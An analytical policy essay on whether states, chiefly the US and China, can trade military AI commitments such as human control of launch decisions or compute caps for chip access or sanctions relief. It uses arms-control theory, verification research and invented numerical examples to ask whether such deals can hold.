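# Military AI commitments in international bargaining: whether they can be traded and whether the deals hold

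## What states would be trading

A military AI commitment is a state's promise to limit or control the use, development or acquisition of artificial intelligence for military purposes. Rivals may want such a promise enough to offer something in return, such as advanced computer chips or relief from sanctions. Issue linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on the outcome of another. In exchange linkage, each side concedes on one issue to gain on another.

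On Monday 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to American AI chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). That Friday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If the US gave China something in return for this understanding, it was evidently not easier access to chips.

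### Military AI commitments

A military AI commitment can limit a decision, a weapon type, an amount of computing power, or how a buyer uses a product. Outsiders can check some of these limits far more easily than others, which affects what anyone would offer in exchange for them.

The best-known limit on a decision concerns nuclear launch. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) compares this wording with the language of 2026. Human control means a person, not an AI system, makes a given military decision, but governments differ on which decisions they mean. Bessent's description of Shenzhen refers first to "any military decisions" and then, in the same sentence, to "major military actions". Read literally, the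 first phrase would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, and the second probably would not. Under either wording, a foreign government has almost nothing to inspect, because a command post looks the same from a satellite whether or not there is a human in the chain.

A limit on a weapon type is closer to traditional arms control because there is a physical object to inspect. For example, a state might promise not to field drones that select and attack people without an operator's approval. But a software update could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one overnight, so counting airframes does little to show whether the state is complying.

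Computing power is easier to count because it comes in chips, and chips cross borders. The United States already applies a limit of this kind, though it binds sellers and is not a promise by China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, caps shipments of certain chips to China and Macau. The total computing power shipped there of a given model may not exceed 50 per cent of what US customers have received of the same model, so a maker that had delivered 400,000 units at home could send at most 200,000.

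The same rule contains the main working example of a limit on end use, the military end-use pledge, in which a chip buyer promises that the chips will not serve armed forces. In the American version, the exporter certifies, partly on information from the buyer, that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work, and that no military user will get remote access to them. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test each shipment, usually by sampling, but the tests measure how powerful the chips are and cannot show who will use them later. The Bureau says it will check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", which leaves open how much it can see inside a Chinese data centre. The rule relies on promises from companies and includes none from the Chinese government.

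The same content can appear in a statement, a political commitment or a treaty. In a statement, a government declares its own view or policy, as China did when it affirmed in its official account of the September 2026 summit in Washington that "AI must be kept under human control". A political commitment is a public promise between states that is not legally binding, while a treaty is legally binding on its parties. The 2024 nuclear wording falls between a statement and a political commitment, because the two governments agreed on a need without spelling out what either would do about it. Form alone is a poor guide to how much a state has given up, since a non-binding text can contain a strict ban and a treaty can contain a vague principle.

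None of these forms guarantees verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping its promise. At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan points out that these arrangements carry no verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. A reporting channel may be useful in a crisis, but it is not a military AI commitment in the sense used here because it places no limits on either government.

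### AI chips and chip controls

According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), China has wanted the US to reopen its controls on chips and chipmaking machines more consistently than anything else it might ask for in return.

A chip is a group of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor material. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* defines an AI chip as one specialised for training AI models or for running them once trained, though Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has said that "there really isn't a completely agreed upon definition". Many AI chips are graphics processing units, which engineers first built to draw video game graphics. According to TechTarget, their ability to do many calculations at once carried over almost perfectly to AI. AI chips matter in bargaining because going without them is expensive. CSET's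 2020 report *AI Chips* found that older or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more for the same AI work.

The same chip can serve civilian and military uses because the arithmetic is the same. A processor that runs a model for drafting emails can also run one that sorts drone footage, and the hardware is identical in both cases. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, describes two routes by which American-designed chips reach the Chinese military. The military can acquire them directly, probably through third-party distributors, or it can adopt a model that a Chinese company trained on them. DeepSeek, a Chinese firm that trains its models on US hardware, appears repeatedly in the military's procurement documents. The second route is harder for an end-use pledge to cover, because a buyer could keep every chip in a civilian building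 and still produce a model that ends up in a command system. The January rule partly addresses this by restricting the transfer of trained models. Bresnick also notes that several military uses, particularly in computer vision, do not need advanced chips.

A state that offers chips in exchange for another state's restraint in military AI gives that state some of the means to break its promise. Offering wheat or tariff cuts instead would avoid this problem.

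Chip controls are export rules, mostly American, that limit who may buy or rent advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The current system dates from a rule of 7 October 2022, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) summarises. Broadly, a seller needs a licence, and officials review the application either under a presumption of denial, meaning they refuse it unless the applicant can show why they should approve it, or case by case, with no presumption either way.

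Regulators have no agreed definition of an AI chip, so they use numerical limits. Since January 2026 the Bureau has reviewed exports to China case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 on a scale called total processing performance (TPP) and moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory. Nvidia's H200 is below both limits. The Bureau still applies a presumption of denial to more powerful chips, and to weaker ones if the exporter does not supply the required certifications.

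Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) applies licence requirements to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, wherever the chips are going. Renting was a bigger gap, because a Chinese company could use chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre over the internet without importing any. The November 2026 rule is an attempt to close that gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 570 chips rated at 21,000 TPP each would reach that level, a small number for a modern data centre. Chips are still smuggled, and Bresnick calls the controls porous.

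"Chip access" can therefore mean more powerful chips, a larger quota, the right to rent chips abroad, or the machines to make them at home. The Bureau can grant most of these quickly because it can change its rules without prior notice or public comment, as it did in January. It can withdraw them just as quickly, although it cannot take back chips already delivered. Congress is also considering bills that would let it review licences for chip sales to China.

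### Blacklists, sanctions, minerals and arms sales

A trade blacklist restricts what a company can buy. The main American one is the Commerce Department's Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell a listed company the American products that the rules cover. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, Washington has used the list more since 2018 to restrict trade with particular Chinese firms in goods with both civilian and military uses. The effects can be severe. An export-control lawyer told The Wire China (2025) that his client, a Singaporean company, was "in limbo".

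Under financial sanctions, the US Treasury can freeze a target's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Foreign banks often stay away too, for fear of losing access to dollars. A company that is only on the Entity List can generally still hold a dollar account and sell its products to American customers, while a company under full financial sanctions can do neither. States value relief from the two measures differently. Removal from the Entity List might give a Chinese technology firm access to American components, but a change to the list would be nearly worthless to a country whose oil revenue is frozen in foreign banks.

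Relief can also come with an end date. In autumn 2025 Washington extended the blacklist to affiliates of listed firms, which The Wire China estimated would add more than 20,000 companies. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) then suspended the change without repealing it, giving Beijing relief from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

The United States could plausibly ask China for minerals in exchange for its own commitment on military AI. China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons, and Bresnick argues that Chinese export controls on them "spooked" Washington into a softer technology policy.

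Arms sales policy is the most speculative item. China might ask Washington to restrain weapons sales to Taiwan. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, an analysis of the May 2026 Trump–Xi summit, reports that Beijing prioritized shifting American positions on Taiwan, with limited success. The idea that Beijing would make a promise about military AI in exchange for a change in arms sales is only an inference from this.

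### Three questions, and what would answer them

1. Can a state exchange a military AI commitment for something else?
2. Does the exchange last?
3. Does promising first lower the price?

The best evidence that a military AI commitment had been traded would be a text that names both halves of the bargain, or matching accounts from both governments. A documented offer that the other side refused would also help, because it would show that a government had set terms for trading the commitment. Timing is weak evidence, since leaders announce many things at summits and two announcements in the same week may be unrelated.

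US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September 2026 that chip controls were outside the talks with China, as Stanciuc reported. After the talks, he repeated that they had not covered high-end chips, according to The Korea Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026). The US is therefore very unlikely to have offered chip access in that round. Washington will trade chip access for money, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records that Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the US government.

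What a state gives in return for a commitment also differs from a precondition, which is a demand on a separate issue that a state must meet before another will talk or agree. In August 2026 a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said the United States must first prove that its own AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Meeting that demand would have secured talks for Washington but no commitment.

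The second question needs some care with words, because people say that a deal "failed" when they mean quite different things:

- There was no deal if neither side ever made its promise depend on the other's. Two separate promises, even simultaneous ones, fall here.
- A deal lapsed if both sides performed until the agreed end date and then did not renew it.
- A deal was broken if one side stopped performing while the term was still running, whether it cheated in secret or withdrew in the open. (A lawyer would separate these, since some agreements permit withdrawal.)
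- A deal held if both sides performed for the whole term, or are still performing under a deal that has not ended.

Durability is how long both sides keep their commitments. It means more if one side had a reason to stop during that time, such as a change of government or a new weapon. A deal collapses when both sides stop keeping their commitments before the agreed end date. A deal that expires on schedule has therefore not collapsed, and a breach by one side leads to collapse only if the other side also stops.

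Real cases can be hard to classify. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China would "effectively eliminate" its export controls on rare earths. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the same controls as suspended until November 2026. If China had brought the controls back that month, it would have broken the deal as the White House described it, but by the contributor's description the deal would simply have lapsed. In July, Greer told the Senate that the United States was not getting enough critical minerals from China (Seth, 2026, *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate*). In September the two sides extended their trade truce to 10 January. The truce at that point is best described as a deal that was holding,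 though one party was unhappy about the deliveries.

That dispute was about shipments, which customs officers can count. If a state broke a promise to keep humans in control of military decisions, the breach might go unnoticed for years, so a lack of reported breaches is weaker evidence that the deal held than it would be for a deal about shipments.

The third question concerns unilateral commitments, which a state makes without requiring anything in return. A rival may see no reason to make concessions for a promise it already has. But the state might still have something to offer, such as a treaty in place of a statement, or inspections. Good evidence on whether promising early weakens a state's bargaining position would be a negotiator who refused concessions because the promise already existed, or a comparison of the terms obtained by two similar states, one of which promised early while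 the other held out. Both are hard to find. Governments rarely publish their refusals, and the comparison could mislead because states that promise early may be the ones that never wanted the weapon much, in which case their promise would have gained them little whenever they made it.

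## Which military AI commitments another state would pay for

For another state to pay for a military AI commitment, four conditions have to hold:

1. The state that would pay (the buyer) values the commitment.
2. The state that would make it (the giver) could credibly refuse.
3. The buyer can check whether the giver is keeping it.
4. The buyer believes the giver when it promises to stop.

The most a buyer should pay for another state's restraint is V × (p − q), where V is what the restraint is worth to the buyer, and p and q are the buyer's estimates of the chance of restraint with and without payment. If V is 100 and payment raises the chance from 20 to 70 per cent, the ceiling is 50. If the giver would almost certainly have held back anyway, and payment raises the chance only from 95 to 97 per cent, the ceiling is 2. p is lower when compliance is hard to check or the giver is not believed.

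Most of the evidence for these conditions comes from nuclear weapons and older arms control, so applying them to AI is reasoning by analogy.

### The case for and against each condition

A state will make concessions for a military AI commitment only if it expects some harm from what the other state promises not to do. Lonergan lists targeting recommendations, autonomous manoeuvre and better back-office work among the military advantages of AI. A rival has reason to want limits on targeting, but would hardly make concessions for limits on payroll software. The strongest objection is that governments also make concessions for things with no military effect. A leader may want an announcement for a summit, or may be under pressure from allies to get one. A vague promise can therefore win some concession, though probably a small one, because the other state can usually get the same announcement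 by making the same promise in return.

A state can charge for restraint only if it can credibly threaten to act otherwise, because a buyer need not pay for what it will get anyway. The United States and China have both endorsed human control over nuclear launch, and Stokes (2025) notes that France and the United Kingdom have issued similar statements. A government that threatened to hand its launch decision to a machine unless it was paid would also be endangering itself, so the threat would be hard to believe. But a buyer might still pay for insurance against a later change of policy. A government that would hold back this year may lose power, or change its mind after seeing a rival's weapon work. The probability of restraint without payment, q, is therefore lower over ten years than over one, which raises the most a buyer would pay. This is a good reason to pay for a commitment that the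 giver cannot easily withdraw, but a weak reason to pay for a political commitment.

If the buyer cannot tell compliance from cheating, it cannot respond to cheating by withholding what it promised in return, so the giver has less reason to comply. States can sometimes check compliance without inspectors. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no verification provisions, but *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) reports that American officials expected their own intelligence services to be able to tell harmless Soviet satellites from orbital weapons. Detecting violations may not be enough, however. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations and goes on observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, detection is of little use unless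 the buyer also acts on it. The ability to check compliance therefore seems necessary for a commitment to earn a large concession, but not sufficient.

The buyer also has to believe that the giver will stop, and will not resume work or demand more a year later. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give the best argument against treating this as a separate condition. They argue that with sufficient monitoring, each side detects cheating immediately and responds, so neither needs to trust the other. This works where monitoring is good, but for much military software it will be poor, and the buyer will have to judge the giver's intentions.

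### Able to go ahead and willing to stop

To win concessions in return for restraint, a state has to convince others both that it can go ahead with a programme and that it is willing to stop. The further the programme advances, the harder it is to convince them that it will stop. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) studies this problem for nuclear latency, the technical capacity to build a bomb.

From historical studies of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, Volpe concludes that more latency seldom brings more bargaining advantage, contrary to the conventional view that a state has most leverage when it is close to having a bomb. A state needs enough capacity to make the threat real, but not so much that others stop believing it would hold back. This middle range corresponds to the capacity to produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. A scholar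 of latent nuclear deterrence who spoke to War on the Rocks also put the means to make fissile material first among the conditions for success, and stressed the need to reassure others.

These states often made quite specific requests. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) describes a 1975 American intelligence assessment that a handful of allies had tried to win concessions by raising the prospect of building their own bombs. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea wanted military assistance and defence commitments, while Japan wanted Okinawa back. The Japanese case is the closest to exchange linkage, since the island had nothing to do with reactors. Many of these attempts failed. The analogy to AI is also loose, because most of these states were bargaining with a protector, whereas the United States and China are rivals of roughly similar strength in AI.

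Coe and Vaynman's work suggests why fissile material might mark the middle range. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are large, slow and few in number, and a state can hardly disguise what they make. Turning the material into a weapon is a small, quick job that a state can pass off as conventional explosives testing. Other states can therefore see that a country with a working plant and no weapons programme could build a weapon, and they have some grounds for thinking it has stopped.

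Military AI has no obvious equivalent of the enrichment plant. A large data centre comes closest, because it is expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. But companies build data centres for commercial reasons, so owning one is not much of a threat, and a state is unlikely to close it to keep a promise about drones. A trained model is probably too close to military use to bargain with, because engineers can copy it at almost no cost and adapt it out of sight, so a promise not to do so would be hard to believe.

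A better candidate is a weapon that a state has tested but not yet produced in quantity. A government could demonstrate an autonomous drone, hold off on mass production and ask for something in return. Factories take time to set up and leave traces, so for a while the threat would be real and a promise not to mass-produce the drone would still be plausible. But the same factory could make remotely piloted drones that need only new software to become autonomous.

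The United States and China are probably too advanced in military AI to trade away the capability as a whole. Both are building it into their armed forces, and neither could convince the other that it had given up the know-how. Nobody would pay a small country with no AI industry to give up something it could neither build nor buy. If there is a middle range of capability in which a state could sell such a commitment, it is probably narrow and limited to things that take time to manufacture.

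### Why checking is hard

Arming costs both sides money that a deal would save, yet arms control deals are rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors may see too much. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why deals are rare, they say, because a state could let inspectors in. In their account, monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it (the transparency requirement) without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal (the security requirement).

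This invented example shows how the transparency requirement works. Two states are dividing something worth 100. An arms race would leave the monitoring state with 60 and its rival with 30, wasting 10. If the rival secretly acquired a new weapon, the rival's payoff would rise from 30 to 70. Each attempt to acquire the weapon reduces the rival's payoff by 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success in a given period. Both states value a gain in the next period at 90 per cent of the same gain today.

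- The temptation to cheat is 0.9 × 0.2 × (70 − 30) − 1, or 6.2.
- The most the monitoring state can offer for compliance is the 10 that the deal saves. The rival loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if monitors catch the attempt first.
- If monitors catch a failed attempt with probability d, the expected loss is 0.9 × 10 × (0.2 + 0.8d). This reaches 6.2 when d is about 61 per cent.

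If the weapon were a little quicker to acquire, with a 25 per cent chance of success per period, monitors would need to catch about 85 per cent of failed attempts. This makes software harder to limit, because a state can change it quickly. Coe and Vaynman similarly say that warships should be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons.

Better detection usually means letting inspectors come closer, which makes the security requirement harder to meet. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how low its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The naval powers did limit large warships,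 which they could monitor through espionage alone.

Negotiators can sometimes soften the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. In the second round it asked for access to a single production facility. It also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of other missiles. The INF Treaty followed in 1987. A military AI agreement would need something comparable, such as a device that confirms that a weapon waits for human approval without exposing how it selects targets.

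Vaynman and Volpe attribute the fact that some technologies are worse than others in this respect to how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the two uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used. Nuclear technology has only the first problem, because it sits in a few isolated places, and this helps explain why states accepted inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Technologies with both problems fall into what they call a "dead zone". Recent drones and cyber weapons are among the 24 weapons technologies they studied, and both fall into this zone. The only arms control agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems.

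They expect AI to end up in the dead zone too, but this is a forecast from their theory. Their cases cover weapons and weapon platforms, not the technologies that enable them. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess. The drawback is that other states can respond to a violation only after it has done damage.

The benefit of better sensors is also uncertain. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit improved satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe place more weight on changes in the missiles, which by then stood in hardened silos and no longer looked like space rockets. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, a limit on military AI would become easier to check only if military systems came to look different from civilian ones, which is not happening with software.

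### What inspectors could verify

Recent research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on large-scale computing, where there is physical equipment to find. Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One method is to rerun part of the declared work in a second data centre that both governments trust, but no such data centre exists yet.

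Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check how a state uses its chips:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. Until engineers make substantial progress on the first three, a determined state could probably get around them. The scheme also covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for months.

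Hidden facilities are a further difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that outsiders can detect, mainly by satellite, most facilities with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Such sites are detectable because they draw around 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A facility equivalent to 1,000 H100s has cooling that looks much like a hospital's, and one equivalent to 100 fits in a 12-metre container. These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state were trying, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden facilities equivalent to between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Ownership records help somewhat. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

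Small projects are likely to escape notice. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models. Scher considers clusters that small effectively undetectable.

Military software in the field runs on little computing hardware. A drone might carry a single processor, which no satellite or power meter will detect. An inspector who opened the drone would learn only what software it was running that day. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model even in civilian data centres, and they say the science of testing models for particular properties is at an early stage. An army's copies would be more scattered, and its officers would be less willing to show them to inspectors.

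### Four commitments compared

The commitments that are easiest to make tend to be worth the least to other states, and those that would have the most effect are hard to check. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Commitment | Value to the buyer | Could the giver credibly refuse? | Can the buyer check? | Would the buyer believe a promise to stop? | Likely price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
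| Human control of nuclear launch | Very high | Hardly | Poorly | Yes, because the giver shares the danger | Close to nothing |
| No autonomous start of major operations | Moderate to high | Partly | Poorly | Doubtful while the terms are vague | Low |
| Ban on a class of autonomous weapons | High | Yes | Hardware partly, software poorly | Doubtful, because new software could undo it | Moderate |
| Cap on military computing power | High | Yes | Total chips fairly well, military share poorly | More than for software, because new capacity takes time | Potentially the highest |

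A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch can be worth little in trade, despite its importance, if the other state would very probably do so without payment. If a buyer values compliance at 1,000 but payment would raise its chance only from 98 to 98.5 per cent, the buyer should pay no more than 5. A weapons ban worth 100 would justify paying up to 30 if payment raised the chance of compliance from 10 to 40 per cent. A buyer might pay more for limits on AI that informs launch decisions, such as attack-warning systems, than for the promise of human control. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), the researcher Lora Saalman sees signs that the United States and China are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems despite their 2024 agreement. A state that accepted limits on these systems would give up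 more, and outsiders would find the limits just as hard to inspect as human control of launch.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent described something close to a promise that AI will not start major operations on its own. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how such a promise would work. AsiaOne reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes a narrower rule, under which only humans could initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

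Another state would probably value Sisson's version more, because a breach would at least have a recognisable effect. The breach would still be hard to prove, because the country under attack might struggle to tell a malfunction from an order, as Sisson acknowledges, and the attacker could always say that an officer had approved the operation.

A ban on a class of autonomous weapons would take away something that armed forces want. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, according to AsiaOne. A state developing such weapons could therefore credibly refuse to give them up. Compliance would be hard to check, since drones are already in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. Negotiators could define the class by physical features, for example by banning all armed drones above a certain range, whether or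 not a person controls them. Inspectors would then have something to measure, but the state accepting the ban would lose many weapons that the other state had no particular objection to, and would presumably want more in return.

A cap on military computing power looks more promising, but counting a country's chips is much easier than determining which ones its military uses. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar problem from the interwar years, when the major powers could have made limits on mechanised forces easier to monitor by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military. The cost to the civilian economy could easily have made such a deal unacceptable. A cap on all of a country's AI chips would likewise be easier to check than a military cap, but very expensive for the country that accepted it.

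A higher cap is easier to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden facility of 50,000 H100-equivalents. Such a facility would leave the giver with twice its allowance if the cap were 50,000, but only 5 per cent more than its allowance if the cap were a million. Coe and Vaynman likewise argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. But a higher cap also restrains the giver less, so the buyer would offer less for it.

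## How linking two issues can produce or prevent an agreement

Linkage can produce an agreement when each state wants something the other can give up without losing much. It can also prevent one when a state makes a deal that both sides want conditional on a demand the other side will not meet.

### Four kinds of linkage

Suppose that state A makes advanced chips and wants state B to limit its autonomous weapons. The two subjects could become connected in four ways:

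- In an exchange, A offers chips that B cannot buy at present, and B accepts the limit in return.
- With a precondition, B refuses to discuss its weapons until A has lifted sanctions on a B company.
- With a threat on a second issue, A says that it will cut off chips B already buys unless B accepts the limit.
- In a package, A and B negotiate over weapons, chips and perhaps tariffs together, and no part takes effect until they have settled every part.

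*Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2000) uses "tie-in" for the rule behind a package, which is that any agreement must cover several subjects. Packages can work, and Putnam (1988) describes one that Western leaders approved at their 1978 Bonn summit. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, and President Jimmy Carter committed the United States to freeing domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam considers it the clearest case up to then of a summit that pleased everyone who attended.

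Whether a proposal is an exchange or a threat depends on what each side regards as normal. Trachtman, in *Institutional Linkage*, gives the example of the United States declining to trade with Myanmar until it meets certain human rights or democracy standards. If the two countries have never traded, this is a condition on a new benefit, but if they already trade, it is a threat to take one away. An offer to resume selling American chips to China could be ambiguous in the same way. Chinese companies could buy most of these chips until the autumn of 2022, so Washington might see the offer as a concession, while Beijing might see it as the end of a punishment and would then presumably offer less in return.

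Scholars have long disagreed about which kind of linkage is typical. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known linkage proposals of their day looked like attempts by a state dominant on one issue to extend its power to others. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they argued that states could also link issues to complete more agreements that benefit both sides.

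Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, separates these motives by modelling two states that each have two options. Two of his three types, coerced and threat-induced linkage, involve pressure, and he compares the threat-induced type to blackmail. The third, mutual linkage, applies when two states acting separately reach a result that both consider worse than another available to them. An exchange of computer chips for military restraint would normally have to be mutual linkage, at least between states strong enough to resist each other's pressure.

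A historical case can fit more than one type. Musgrave's *Entangling Alliances* (2010) recounts how, between 1969 and 1972, President Richard Nixon got Japan to restrict its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War. Each side gave something and got something, as in an exchange, but Musgrave treats it as a stronger state imposing an unpalatable deal on a weaker one. Nixon refused to use the same method on Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, even though their textiles threatened the same American industry and similar leverage was available. Having leverage on a second issue is therefore a poor guide to whether a government will use it.

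### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. If B limits its military AI, A gains 6 and B loses 4. If A gives B access to A's chips, B gains 7 and A loses 3, because A gives up part of its technological lead.

B would lose 4 by accepting the limit, and A would lose 3 by opening its chip market, so neither will do so without getting something in return. If they exchange these concessions, A gains 6 − 3 = 3 and B gains 7 − 4 = 3. The table shows this result and three changes that would undo it.

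| Proposal | A's gain | B's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit alone | 6 | −4 | B refuses |
| Chips alone | −3 | 7 | A refuses |
| Limit and chips | 3 | 3 | Both accept |
| Limit and chips, but B values the chips at only 3 | 3 | −1 | B refuses |
| Limit and chips, but the chips strengthen the forces A wants to limit, so they cost A 7 | −1 | 3 | A refuses |
| Limit and chips, but A sees only a 40 per cent chance that B will keep the limit | −0.6 | 3 if it complies, 7 if it cheats | A refuses |

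*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) describes the general pattern using a zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Adding an issue can create or enlarge this zone, but it can also shrink or destroy it. In the example, neither issue has a zone on its own, but combining them creates a fairly wide one. If the value and cost of chips are proportional to the quantity, A could offer as little as 58 per cent of the access and B would still come out slightly ahead.

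A could pay cash for the limit instead of offering chip access. The limit is worth 6 to A and costs B 4, so a payment of 5 would leave each side better off by 1. B could likewise buy chip access for 5, and the two sales together would produce the same total gain as the exchange. Governments sometimes pay for restraint, but a large cash transfer to a military rival would be hard to defend at home, and chips can serve as a substitute.

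The exchange also has to be better for both sides than a cash sale. Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, argues that a state does not gain political influence over another just because the other depends on it more economically. Trading economic resources for political concessions has to leave both sides better off than bargaining over the economic gains alone. Suppose the limit would cost B 6.5. The exchange would still give A 3 and B 0.5. But if A sold the chips for 6.2 in cash, without the limit, A would gain 3.2 and B 0.8, so both would prefer the sale. The exchange makes sense only if the limit is worth more to A than it costs B. Washington has already agreed to take money for H200 sales, so a Chinese promise on military AI would have to be worth more to it than that payment.

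### Three ways the exchange can fail

If B values the chips at 3 instead of 7, it loses 1 from the exchange. This could happen if B's own chip industry improved, and Chinese demand for American chips does appear to be falling. A might be able to save the deal by offering 50% more chips. B would value them at 4.5 and A would lose 4.5 by giving them up, so overall B would gain 0.5 and A would gain 1.5. Beyond some quantity, though, B may have no use for more chips.

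The more serious problem is that chips, unlike wheat or tariff cuts, could strengthen the forces that the deal is meant to limit. Suppose that by supplying chips, A loses 3 from a reduced technological lead and another 4 because B's armed forces get better AI. A then gives up 7 for something worth 6.

A smaller sale could solve this if the military danger shrank in proportion to the shipment. At 70 per cent of the original quantity, the chips would then be worth 4.9 to B and A would lose 4.9 by selling them, for a net gain of 1.1 to A and 0.9 to B. But B's armed forces might need only a small share of the chips and could take that share first, which would leave A almost as exposed as under the full sale.

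The harm also depends on whether B keeps its promise. Suppose that the chips give B's armed forces an extra benefit only if B breaks the limit, and that A would then lose 4. If A thinks B will keep the limit with probability p, A's expected gain is 6p − 3 − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 7, so A should accept only if p is above 70 per cent. If A instead gave up something that it also valued at 3 but that had no military use, its expected gain would be 6p − 3, and it could accept if p were above 50 per cent. Offering chips therefore requires more trust than offering most other things, and there is little basis for that trust in military AI.

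A military end-use pledge is meant to bring A's cost back down from 7 to 3, but it helps only to the extent that A believes it. A would then be relying on two promises from B or from companies under its authority, and if B were willing to break one, it would probably be willing to break the other.

Doubt about compliance can be enough to stop the exchange, even when the payment is harmless. At p = 40 per cent, A expects to get 2.4 in return for a payment that costs it 3. The 50 per cent threshold assumes that B would never have limited itself without payment. If there was a 30 per cent chance that B would have limited itself anyway, A would have to be more than 80 per cent confident that B would comply.

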